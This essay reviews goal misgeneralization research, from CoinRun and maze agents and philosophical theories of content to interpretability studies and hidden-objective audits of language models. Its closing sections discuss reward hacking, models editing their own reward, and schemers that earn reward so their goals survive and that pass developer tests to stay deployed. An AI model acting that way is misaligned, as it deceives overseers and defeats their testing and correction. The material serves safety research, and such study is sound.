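The usual reply relies on a distinction drawn by Elliott Sober. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it do better on average, but selection *for* it only if having it causes them to do better. Sober illustrates this with a sorting toy. In Fodor's version, a filter with round holes sorts marbles, and all the round ones are red. The filter lets through red marbles, but it selects for roundness, because colour has no effect on whether a marble fits. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) points out that Fodor accepts this about the filter, although the filter has no mind either. Sober sees no reason why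 mechanisms in nature can't determine which trait is selected for in the same way.

In CoinRun, we can apply Sober's test by reading the scoring code, which rewards only touching the coin. Training therefore selected for touching the coin, and reaching the end of the level only accompanied it. Yet the agents learned to go to the end. Sober is right that there is a fact about what caused the reward, but the equal-updates argument shows that this fact cannot affect the network as long as the coin is always at the end of the level. The designers' intentions don't settle the agent's goal either, just as breeding zinnias for their price doesn't give the zinnias the goal of selling for a high price.

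The frog also raises a difficulty that Sober's distinction doesn't remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the frog got fed *by* detecting small dark moving things. Detecting them and eating something nutritious both helped cause the frog's success, so neither was a side effect like the marbles' colour. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun reached the coin by running right, so training selected for running right as well as for touching the coin.

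Millikan and Neander try to choose between such descriptions and reach different answers. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so she takes the state to mean that there is frog food there. Neander looks at how the visual system produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutrition, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. She therefore takes the state to mean that there is something small, dark and moving.

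The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to find it. The trait spread only because it keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will rush towards it. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way", so the kimu are wrong about where the danger is. On Neander's theory the state represents red, so it is accurate because the flag is red.

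The flag among the snorf resembles the moved coin. Suppose the coin agent has an internal state that makes it run right. In training, acting on that state led to reward only because there was a coin to the right. On Millikan's approach, the state therefore means something like "coin to the right", and an agent that has just run past a moved coin is misrepresenting where the coin is. On Neander's approach, what the state means depends on what the network responds to. If the network responds to walls and platforms but not to coins, training can't have selected it for detecting coins, so the state isn't about coins and the agent isn't wrong about where the coin is.

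So when the agent runs past the coin, it can count either as misrepresenting where the coin is or as pursuing something else. The two theories don't predict different behaviour, and both face objections. Critics say that Millikan's theory makes the content of representations too specific, since snapping helped frogs only when the fly carried no disease and no crow was standing nearby. Neander's is mainly a theory of perception, so it would have to be extended to cover goals.

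It is also unclear how far either theory applies to networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, on which learning from feedback can give internal states their content without any evolutionary history. Like Neander's approach, Shea's requires evidence about the inside of the network, which a list of rewards doesn't provide. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a more recent contribution to the debate about frogs, says that nobody has yet answered the indeterminacy objection satisfactorily.

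### Wrong goals despite evidence against them

Ties in the reward can't explain every case. In Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues' third game, an agent moves through a maze picking up keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The equal-updates argument doesn't apply here, because the agent picks up a key before it opens a chest, so a reward for picking up keys would have produced a different training log.

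The agent was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When it was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open another chest, but with 10 keys and 5 chests, the sixth key is useless. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so training didn't penalise collecting every key, though it would have penalised an agent that never used them. The two reward functions differed, but pursuing one led to behaviour that scored well on the other. Keys were also the denser target, which may have made them easier to learn about.

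The maze produced a similar result. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region in the top right corner where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed cheese. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

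Shah and colleagues give another example, Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield. If it is, the monster and the shield both disappear. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't make this mistake, because they had also trained with no monsters around.

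The agent trained on short episodes was rewarded for apples and never for shields. Shah and colleagues point out that its training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. They also found that its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields, so there may be no single answer to which goal it learned.

In all these cases, the agent lost little reward during training by pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, and scale the total reward on each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each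 distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops at a policy that is only within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy.

The theorem proves only that this can happen. To find out when it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple grid games, two with a mouse and cheese and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

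### Looking for the levels that tell goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of what is possible. The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\ell$ is its regret,

$$G(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell),$$

where $V$ is the average total reward a policy earns there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

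In theory, this method, called minimax regret, prevents goal misgeneralization. If policies receive a full description of the level, some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare that level was in training. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over levels and a rare one hardly affects the average.

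In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and estimate the best possible score on each. The most advanced version could edit levels and had exact best scores from a graph algorithm. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Versions that estimated the best score were usually better than ordinary training but still failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. In Keys and Chests, the version that edited levels using estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom opens many chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimates there were probably too low.

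If training contains no distinguishing levels, the method helps only if the adversary can create some by editing. We would expect this from the equal-updates argument, since the scores have to differ somewhere before training can respond to the difference. The method also requires a reward function that is correct on strange levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about.

Making an agent more capable in general does not by itself correct its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned model of reward. Improving the environment model should help the agent make fewer mistakes in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

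### What the reward can still tell us

We could learn from a complete description of the coin agent's network that it makes "right" the most probable action on a certain screen, but not that the agent has thereby failed. Judging failure requires a standard, which a teleological explanation supplies by specifying what training was supposed to produce. Both definitions of goal misgeneralization depend on such a standard. Langosco and colleagues require a low reward in the new environment, and Shah and colleagues require a departure from the intended goal.

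However, the training record alone doesn't determine whether running past the coin is a failure. A rule that rewards reaching the end of the level fits the record perfectly, and under that rule the run is a success. We call it a failure because the code rewards getting the coin, which is also what the designers wanted.

When an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze must choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it isn't obvious which choice should be rewarded. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines. A designer who wanted it to collect yellow things would have been satisfied with the same agent.

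Researchers who know the reward and the training levels can also list likely proxies to test, starting with anything simple or frequent that coincided with reward.

Two more examples from Shah and colleagues show how varied the list can be. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by asking the user for their values. When they then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. Because every example included a question to the user, asking one had become part of the task. In the other example, only the agent's own actions changed its environment. It earned reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly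 every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

For a system that works in the world at large, too many features stay fixed during training to test them all. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and still pushes for restaurant meals during it. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training, as were the absence of a major world war and countless other things. Changes in most of these features probably do no harm, but we can't tell from the reward history which ones will. We also can't estimate how common the harmful ones are from the experiments so far, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong. They suggest varying such features systematically and measuring how often an agent has relied on them.

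## Whether looking inside an agent reveals its goal

In CoinRun, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall earn the same rewards, so researchers have looked for the difference inside the networks. To show that an agent represents a goal, they would need to find an internal state that varies with something like the coin's position, and show that changing only that state redirects the agent. Several studies of game-playing agents have found states that at least partly meet both conditions, but what those states represent is often less clear.

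### What a "coin detector" detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent trained on levels that always had the coin at the end. Each image-processing layer in the agent's network produces a set of grids called channels, with one number for each region of the screen. Hilton and colleagues combined the middle layer's channels into a few features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. For a given screen, these contributions add up to the difference between the critic's estimate and what it would be if the layer's outputs were all zero. Different features responded to buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

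The features explained some of the critic's mistakes. In one case, its estimate of the chance of finishing jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have been detecting some buzzsaws by other means.

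They didn't do this experiment for coins, and the label "coin" is less secure, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. If $c$ and $w$ are 1 when the coin and the wall are visible and 0 otherwise, the contribution is

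$$a\,c + b\,w = (a+b)\,c \quad \text{whenever } c = w.$$

Screens on which the two always go together reveal the sum $a+b$ but not $a$ or $b$. The same problem affects the label for a single unit:

| What is on the screen | Unit that detects coins | Unit that detects end walls | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | High | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin only | High | Low | Low |
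| Wall only | Low | High | Low |

If researchers have tested a unit only on screens like those in the top two rows, the label "coin detector" is as ambiguous as the reward. Langosco and colleagues later tested the agent from *Understanding RL Vision* on levels where the coin had been moved, and it ran past the coin, as their own agents did. The coin also generally stopped raising the critic's estimate. The critic may have detected the coin less well or given it less weight.

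Researchers can test the unit on screens from the bottom two rows, which they can draw even if training never included them. As with the corridor robots, they could also just watch the agent on such levels. But looking inside can distinguish an agent that doesn't detect a moved coin from one that detects it and doesn't act on it, and the two might need different repairs. Both methods require someone to think of moving the coin.

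### Cheese channels in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, a network with 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese all over the maze, so they could tell a response to the cheese from a response to the corner.

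About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. By looking at pictures of their activity, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activity of these channels in one maze with their activity in another, and checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed that move 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location. They seem to carry some other information too, since otherwise the replacement should never have changed the move when the cheese was in the same place.

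Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how easily they could draw it to a given square, they used the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that it takes each correct step on the direct path there:

$$\text{score} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

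In small mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a mouse with a 0.65 chance of making the right move at each step has only about a 1% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move, though it may still arrive by a less direct route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track cheese.

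The channels are good evidence that the mouse represents where the cheese is and uses that information. But the designers wanted the mouse to find the cheese, and Mini and colleagues found no comparable set of channels for the corner, so their study explains the intended behaviour better than the goal misgeneralization. They calculated a pattern of activity that drew the mouse towards the corner when added to the network, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there.

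### One goal or several tendencies

In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues predicted the choice from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes divide. They were right 82.4% of the time in mazes they hadn't used for fitting, which removed more than a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for how far it had to walk.

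Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Someone looking for a single goal may object that these are just habits. A defender of mechanistic explanation can accept either description and specify each tendency and what triggers it. "Goes to nearby cheese and otherwise heads for the top right" is a useful description if it predicts the mouse's choices in new mazes.

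Adding conditions makes it easier to fit any behaviour after the fact, which is why the test on new mazes matters. A list of tendencies is also less useful to an engineer than a single goal would be. An agent with one stable goal would pursue it in unfamiliar settings, but the conditions that trigger each tendency may combine in untested ways in those settings.

### Plans that start from a target

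The maze mouse could head for cheese without working out the steps in advance. Sokoban is harder to play that way. The player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of what its actions would do.

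They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. To look for this information, they trained linear probes. A probe takes the 32 activations $g$ that the network stores for a square in one layer and calculates a score for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never):

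$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short and a long route, added the vector $w_k$ for "never" to squares on the short route, and added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes.

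| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: trained vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time once these representations had formed, which also suggests that it uses them to plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan, and they support their account of how this one searches mainly with examples.

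Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much more of the search in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

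The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps, leaving room for another route.
4. Where two routes compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

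Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

This is the best case so far for a represented goal, because the locations of the targets help to determine the plan, and the plan determines the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal search. They also found that the objective differs slightly from the reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but its network doesn't give longer paths lower values. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its search tends to connect that path first. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths.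 The reward alone explains why training favoured short paths, but it wouldn't be enough to predict this failure.

Neither Sokoban study was designed to separate targets from whatever else occurred with them in training, so "target" has some of the same ambiguity as "coin".

### Finding a move and not playing it

Chess networks show why finding a mechanism isn't enough to predict behaviour. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, not directly from reward. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version couldn't.

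For each puzzle, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered board into the original. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's *following* move would land. Replacing that square's activity in the tenth layer reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, even the most important one had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe predicted the following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

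Jenner and colleagues don't explain precisely how the look-ahead works, and they chose puzzles that were likely to require it. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often doesn't play the move its look-ahead finds. They worked out which move the network would play at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing further. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues indicated that the look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice,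 and the late layers shifted the output toward safer moves.

When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's tendency to guard against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. But anyone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong moves in these positions, so a mechanistic explanation of behaviour has to include any mechanisms that compete with the one researchers have found.

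### How far to trust an edited network

Many of these conclusions depend on putting networks into states that may never occur in normal play. Mini and colleagues chose 5.5 as the value for their single edited activation by trying different values on one maze. They were surprised that the network behaved coherently after some of their edits, since its training had not prepared it for them. An edit may therefore show what researchers can make a network do rather than what normally causes its behaviour.

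One of their results illustrates the difficulty. They recorded how the network's activity in a maze differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. If the difference simply represented how strongly the mouse was attracted to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. Subtracting it makes the activity roughly what it would normally be in a maze without cheese, but doubling it may produce activity that never normally occurs.

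Random edits can also produce the result researchers are looking for. In the Sokoban experiment, random vectors sent the agent along the desired route in about 30% of levels, though the rate varied a lot between vectors. Without this control, the trained vectors' success would have looked even more impressive than it was.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using activity that the network produces itself, as in the maze replacement experiment and the one with altered chess boards. Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate the rest from the current screen. Researchers can also compare an edit with the real change it is meant to imitate, as Mini and colleagues did when they moved the actual cheese. But even borrowed activity can produce an odd mixture. If 11 channels indicate cheese on the left and the rest of the network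 indicates cheese on the right, no real maze could produce that combination.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

Researchers have started to look for goals inside language-model agents too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes for an agent's distance from its goal, its planned actions and its map of a grid. The agent's activations held more of the map and longer plans before it reasoned about a move, and were more focused on the next action afterwards. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict goal-directed behaviour without being told the goals. Probes identified the current subgoal about half the time from the network's deeper layers, compared with 30% from earlier ones.

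In all these experiments, the researchers knew the task and could guess what to look for. An auditor checking a new model for unwanted goals wouldn't have that advantage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this situation by training a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective and asking four teams to find it.

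The objective concerned reward models, networks that imitate human ratings and supply the reward when developers train a chatbot. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases and for not revealing why. The model also exploited the other five and new biases described in its prompt, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

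Marks and colleagues define an "objective" as a goal that the model's behaviour consistently fits in many settings, including new ones. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal, so it is close to the definition of a behavioural objective.

| Team | Access | How the team found the invented documents | Time taken (total researcher-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 hours (1.5) |
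| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features, and replies that the team began and the model continued | 11 hours (31) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team began, and keyword searches | 6 hours (10) |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Did not find them | Over 14 hours (over 70) |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features. Researchers label each feature by reading the training text that activates it most. One member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features activated, and found one whose most activating text was about biased reward models. That text came from the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the documents the teams received.

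This success for looking inside is less clear than it first looks, because Marks and colleagues later found one of the invented documents without using the audited model. They put Team 1's sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, and the document came up as the 20th result. The features did help in some cases where this kind of search failed. For example, some were active when the model simply put chocolate in a recipe, and two were active at the start of nearly all its replies. Strengthening or weakening such features often had a large effect on the biased behaviour, but the effect was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers expected, and they couldn't explain why.

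All three successful teams had the training data, and Team 4 didn't. Team 4 noticed odd behaviour but couldn't rule out that the trainers had directly rewarded each oddity. Checking the data could have ruled this out in many cases. So the experiment is better evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation than for relying on mechanism alone. It may also have been too easy for the teams with data, because the documents explicitly contained the key facts, whereas no document describes the tendencies that an agent like the maze mouse learns from reward. With only four teams of different sizes, the times don't reliably rank the methods.

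*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later provided a similar model for other researchers to test. Anthropic's *AuditBench* allows larger comparisons, with 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and are all trained not to confess. An automated investigator sometimes benefited from tools that look inside these models, but it did best with tools that only question them.

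### Where the standard of error comes from

As with the coin agent, even a complete description of the maze mouse's network wouldn't show that going to the corner is a mistake. A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply that the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from the designers, who wanted the mouse to find cheese, which it failed to do.

This reply brings teleology back, because it refers to what the agent is for, but it doesn't need a history of selection. A faulty maze-solver that a programmer wrote by hand fails by the same standard, although nothing selected it. The puzzles that the chess network gets wrong are a similar case. Sandmann and colleagues wanted to know whether the fault lay with the network or with its training objective, which was to match the results of a search. They ran that search on each puzzle and found that, on average, 93.1% of the search effort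 went to the correct move. The positions had probably never come up in training, so training had never selected for the right answers to them, but the objective still implied what those answers were.

The designers' intention, the reward function and the history of selection can each supply a standard, and they don't always agree:

| Case | Designers' intention | Reward function, applied to the new case | What training selected for |
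|---|---|---|---|
| The coin agent runs past a moved coin | Error | Error | Depends on how we describe the function |
| An agent scores points through a loophole, as it did in training | Error | Success | Success |
| A network that got the coin agent's weights by chance runs past a moved coin | Error, if the designers use it to collect coins | Error | No function, so no error |

The loophole case is a good reason to prefer the designers' intention, because an engineer wouldn't want to call that agent a success. The designers can also say what they wanted, although they may not have considered every case. Biologists can't appeal to a designer's intention for a kidney, so Millikan relies on history instead.

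This standard is harder to apply to the parts of a network, because nobody intended any particular channel in the mouse's network to track cheese. If a channel works properly when it contributes to what the designers want, then damaging the part that sends the mouse to the top right corner would be an improvement, since the mouse would find more cheese. On the selected-effects theory, the damaged part would be malfunctioning, because sending the mouse to that corner led to reward in training.

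## Whether language-model agents pursue the reward they were trained on

Unlike the coin agent, a language model can know that it is being trained. The text it first learns from includes accounts of reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that exploit them, so it already has a concept of reward when developers begin rewarding it for finishing tasks. Reward is the number that changes the model's weights, but the model's network may also represent reward and aim at it.

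Turner accepts that this weakens part of his 2022 case against expecting trained agents to aim at reward. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. People come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has the concept from the start, so if it acts on a thought about reward and succeeds, training can strengthen that thought. He also suspects that models learn from their training text that clever AIs always want reward, and then imitate them. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

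A reward-seeker is an agent that chooses actions because it expects reward for them. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives an argument much like Christiano's for expecting capable models to become reward-seekers: a model with any other aim will sometimes miss out on reward in training, and the updates will then push it towards caring about reward. He also gives reasons for doubt. People don't generally become reward-seekers, with the possible exception of drug addicts. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do where it plainly won't be scored. It might want the reinforcement itself, or to act in ways the training process would have rewarded. These two aims would lead to different behaviour once training ends, or if the agent can edit the code that scores it.

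### A coding agent and its possible motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict what motives training will produce. It treats an AI system's decisions as the combined effect of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that affect what it does. A pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the probabilities of the system's actions. Training selects a pattern when it increases that pattern's influence. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some result. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the network has separate parts for beliefs and desires.

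The main example is a coding agent whose reward on each task is

$$R = T + M,$$

where $T$ is the number of tests its code passes and $M$ is a score from a reward model. To find out whether training favours a motive, we ask what the motive would lead the agent to do, how much reward that would earn, and therefore how much influence the motive would have once people are using the finished system.

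Suppose a task has ten tests, two of which are mistaken and fail correct code. An agent that just wants to write correct code passes eight tests and gets a score of 4 from the reward model, for a total of 12. Another agent satisfies the mistaken tests too and writes its code to impress the reward model, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15. Training favours the second agent, but at least three kinds of motive could be behind what it does:

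- It may be a reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris place reward-seekers in a wider class of "fitness-seekers", which also includes agents that want selection itself, meaning that they want to keep their influence over what the system does after training.
- It may be a "schemer", which wants something that selection would help it get, such as long-term power or a world full of paperclips. It earns reward so that its goal survives until there is more to gain.
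- It may have a mixture of narrower motives, such as wanting tests to pass whether or not they are right, and wanting code to look good. None of these need involve the idea of reward.

We can estimate this roughly with the replicator equation by treating influence as a total that the motives share. Suppose the wish to write correct code starts with 70% of the influence and the three alternatives start with 10% each. The average reward is 12.9. The wish to write correct code earns 0.9 less than that, so its share starts falling at a rate of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Each alternative earns 2.1 more than the average, so its share starts growing at 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21. Because the reward was flawed, selection removes the motive the developers wanted, but the three alternatives keep equal shares however long training continues.

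Whether training reinforces a motive can also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants the log file of its rewards to show a high number. As long as its best method is to pass tests, training reinforces this motive as much as any other. If the agent learns to edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, training no longer reinforces the motive.

### What decides between equally successful motives

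Reward alone can't decide between schemers, reward-seekers and agents with a mixture of habits, and the other considerations conflict. Some people expect a schemer because schemers can have a vast number of different long-term goals. Critics reply that counting possible goals proves nothing without evidence about which ones networks tend to learn. Schemers also have to reason about how reward serves a distant goal, which takes time. This favours reward-seekers over schemers, and simple habits are quicker still. But a mixture of habits does badly in a new kind of task, where an agent that works out what the grader rewards can succeed immediately. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each might be enough.

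The agent's starting point matters too. Many current models probably finish training without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried to, so they stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text. Because the starting point matters, Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect the most successful motive to displace all the others. They compare reward to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, since it shifts the odds between motives but the final odds still depend on those at the start of training.

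Developers also test their models and discard or retrain the ones they don't like. This should weed out reward-seekers. If developers credibly offer a reward-seeker a high reward for doing something harmful, it will accept, even if it knows that they will then train the tendency away. A schemer would refuse in order to stay in use. So a test that catches reward-seekers may miss schemers, which are more dangerous, and leave them in use if developers have no other way of finding them.

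In a 2026 clarification, Mallen said that the model leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about its own motives and revises them, and that reflection might be the main influence on what AI systems want. The model also largely leaves out cultural processes. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors, and AI systems that share memories and exchange messages could likewise pick up motives after training. Selection by reward would then explain only where their motives started.

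### Exploiting a reward and wanting it

Language models often score well in ways their designers didn't want, such as by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. People call this reward hacking, and some take it as proof that Turner was wrong. He replies that the term covers two different behaviors. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended solution that happens to earn reward. In reward optimization, the agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. His 2022 argument was about reward optimization, while nearly all the examples from real models are of specification gaming.

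The distinction holds even when a model writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward". Turner lists four things this could mean:

1. The model is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
2. It is imitating the way AI systems talk in the text it learned from.
3. It wants reward as a means to something else.
4. It wants reward for itself.

As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model by small steps to modify its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That counts against a strong desire to tamper, but a model can choose its actions to get reward without changing the reward function. Turner agrees that experiments haven't ruled this out.

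His standard for changing his mind is demanding. A model would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and to have developed these behaviors through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward. A model that falls well short of this standard could still be dangerous, because an agent that will do almost anything to make its tests pass can cause a lot of damage whether or not it pursues reward.

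### When exploitation spreads to other behaviour

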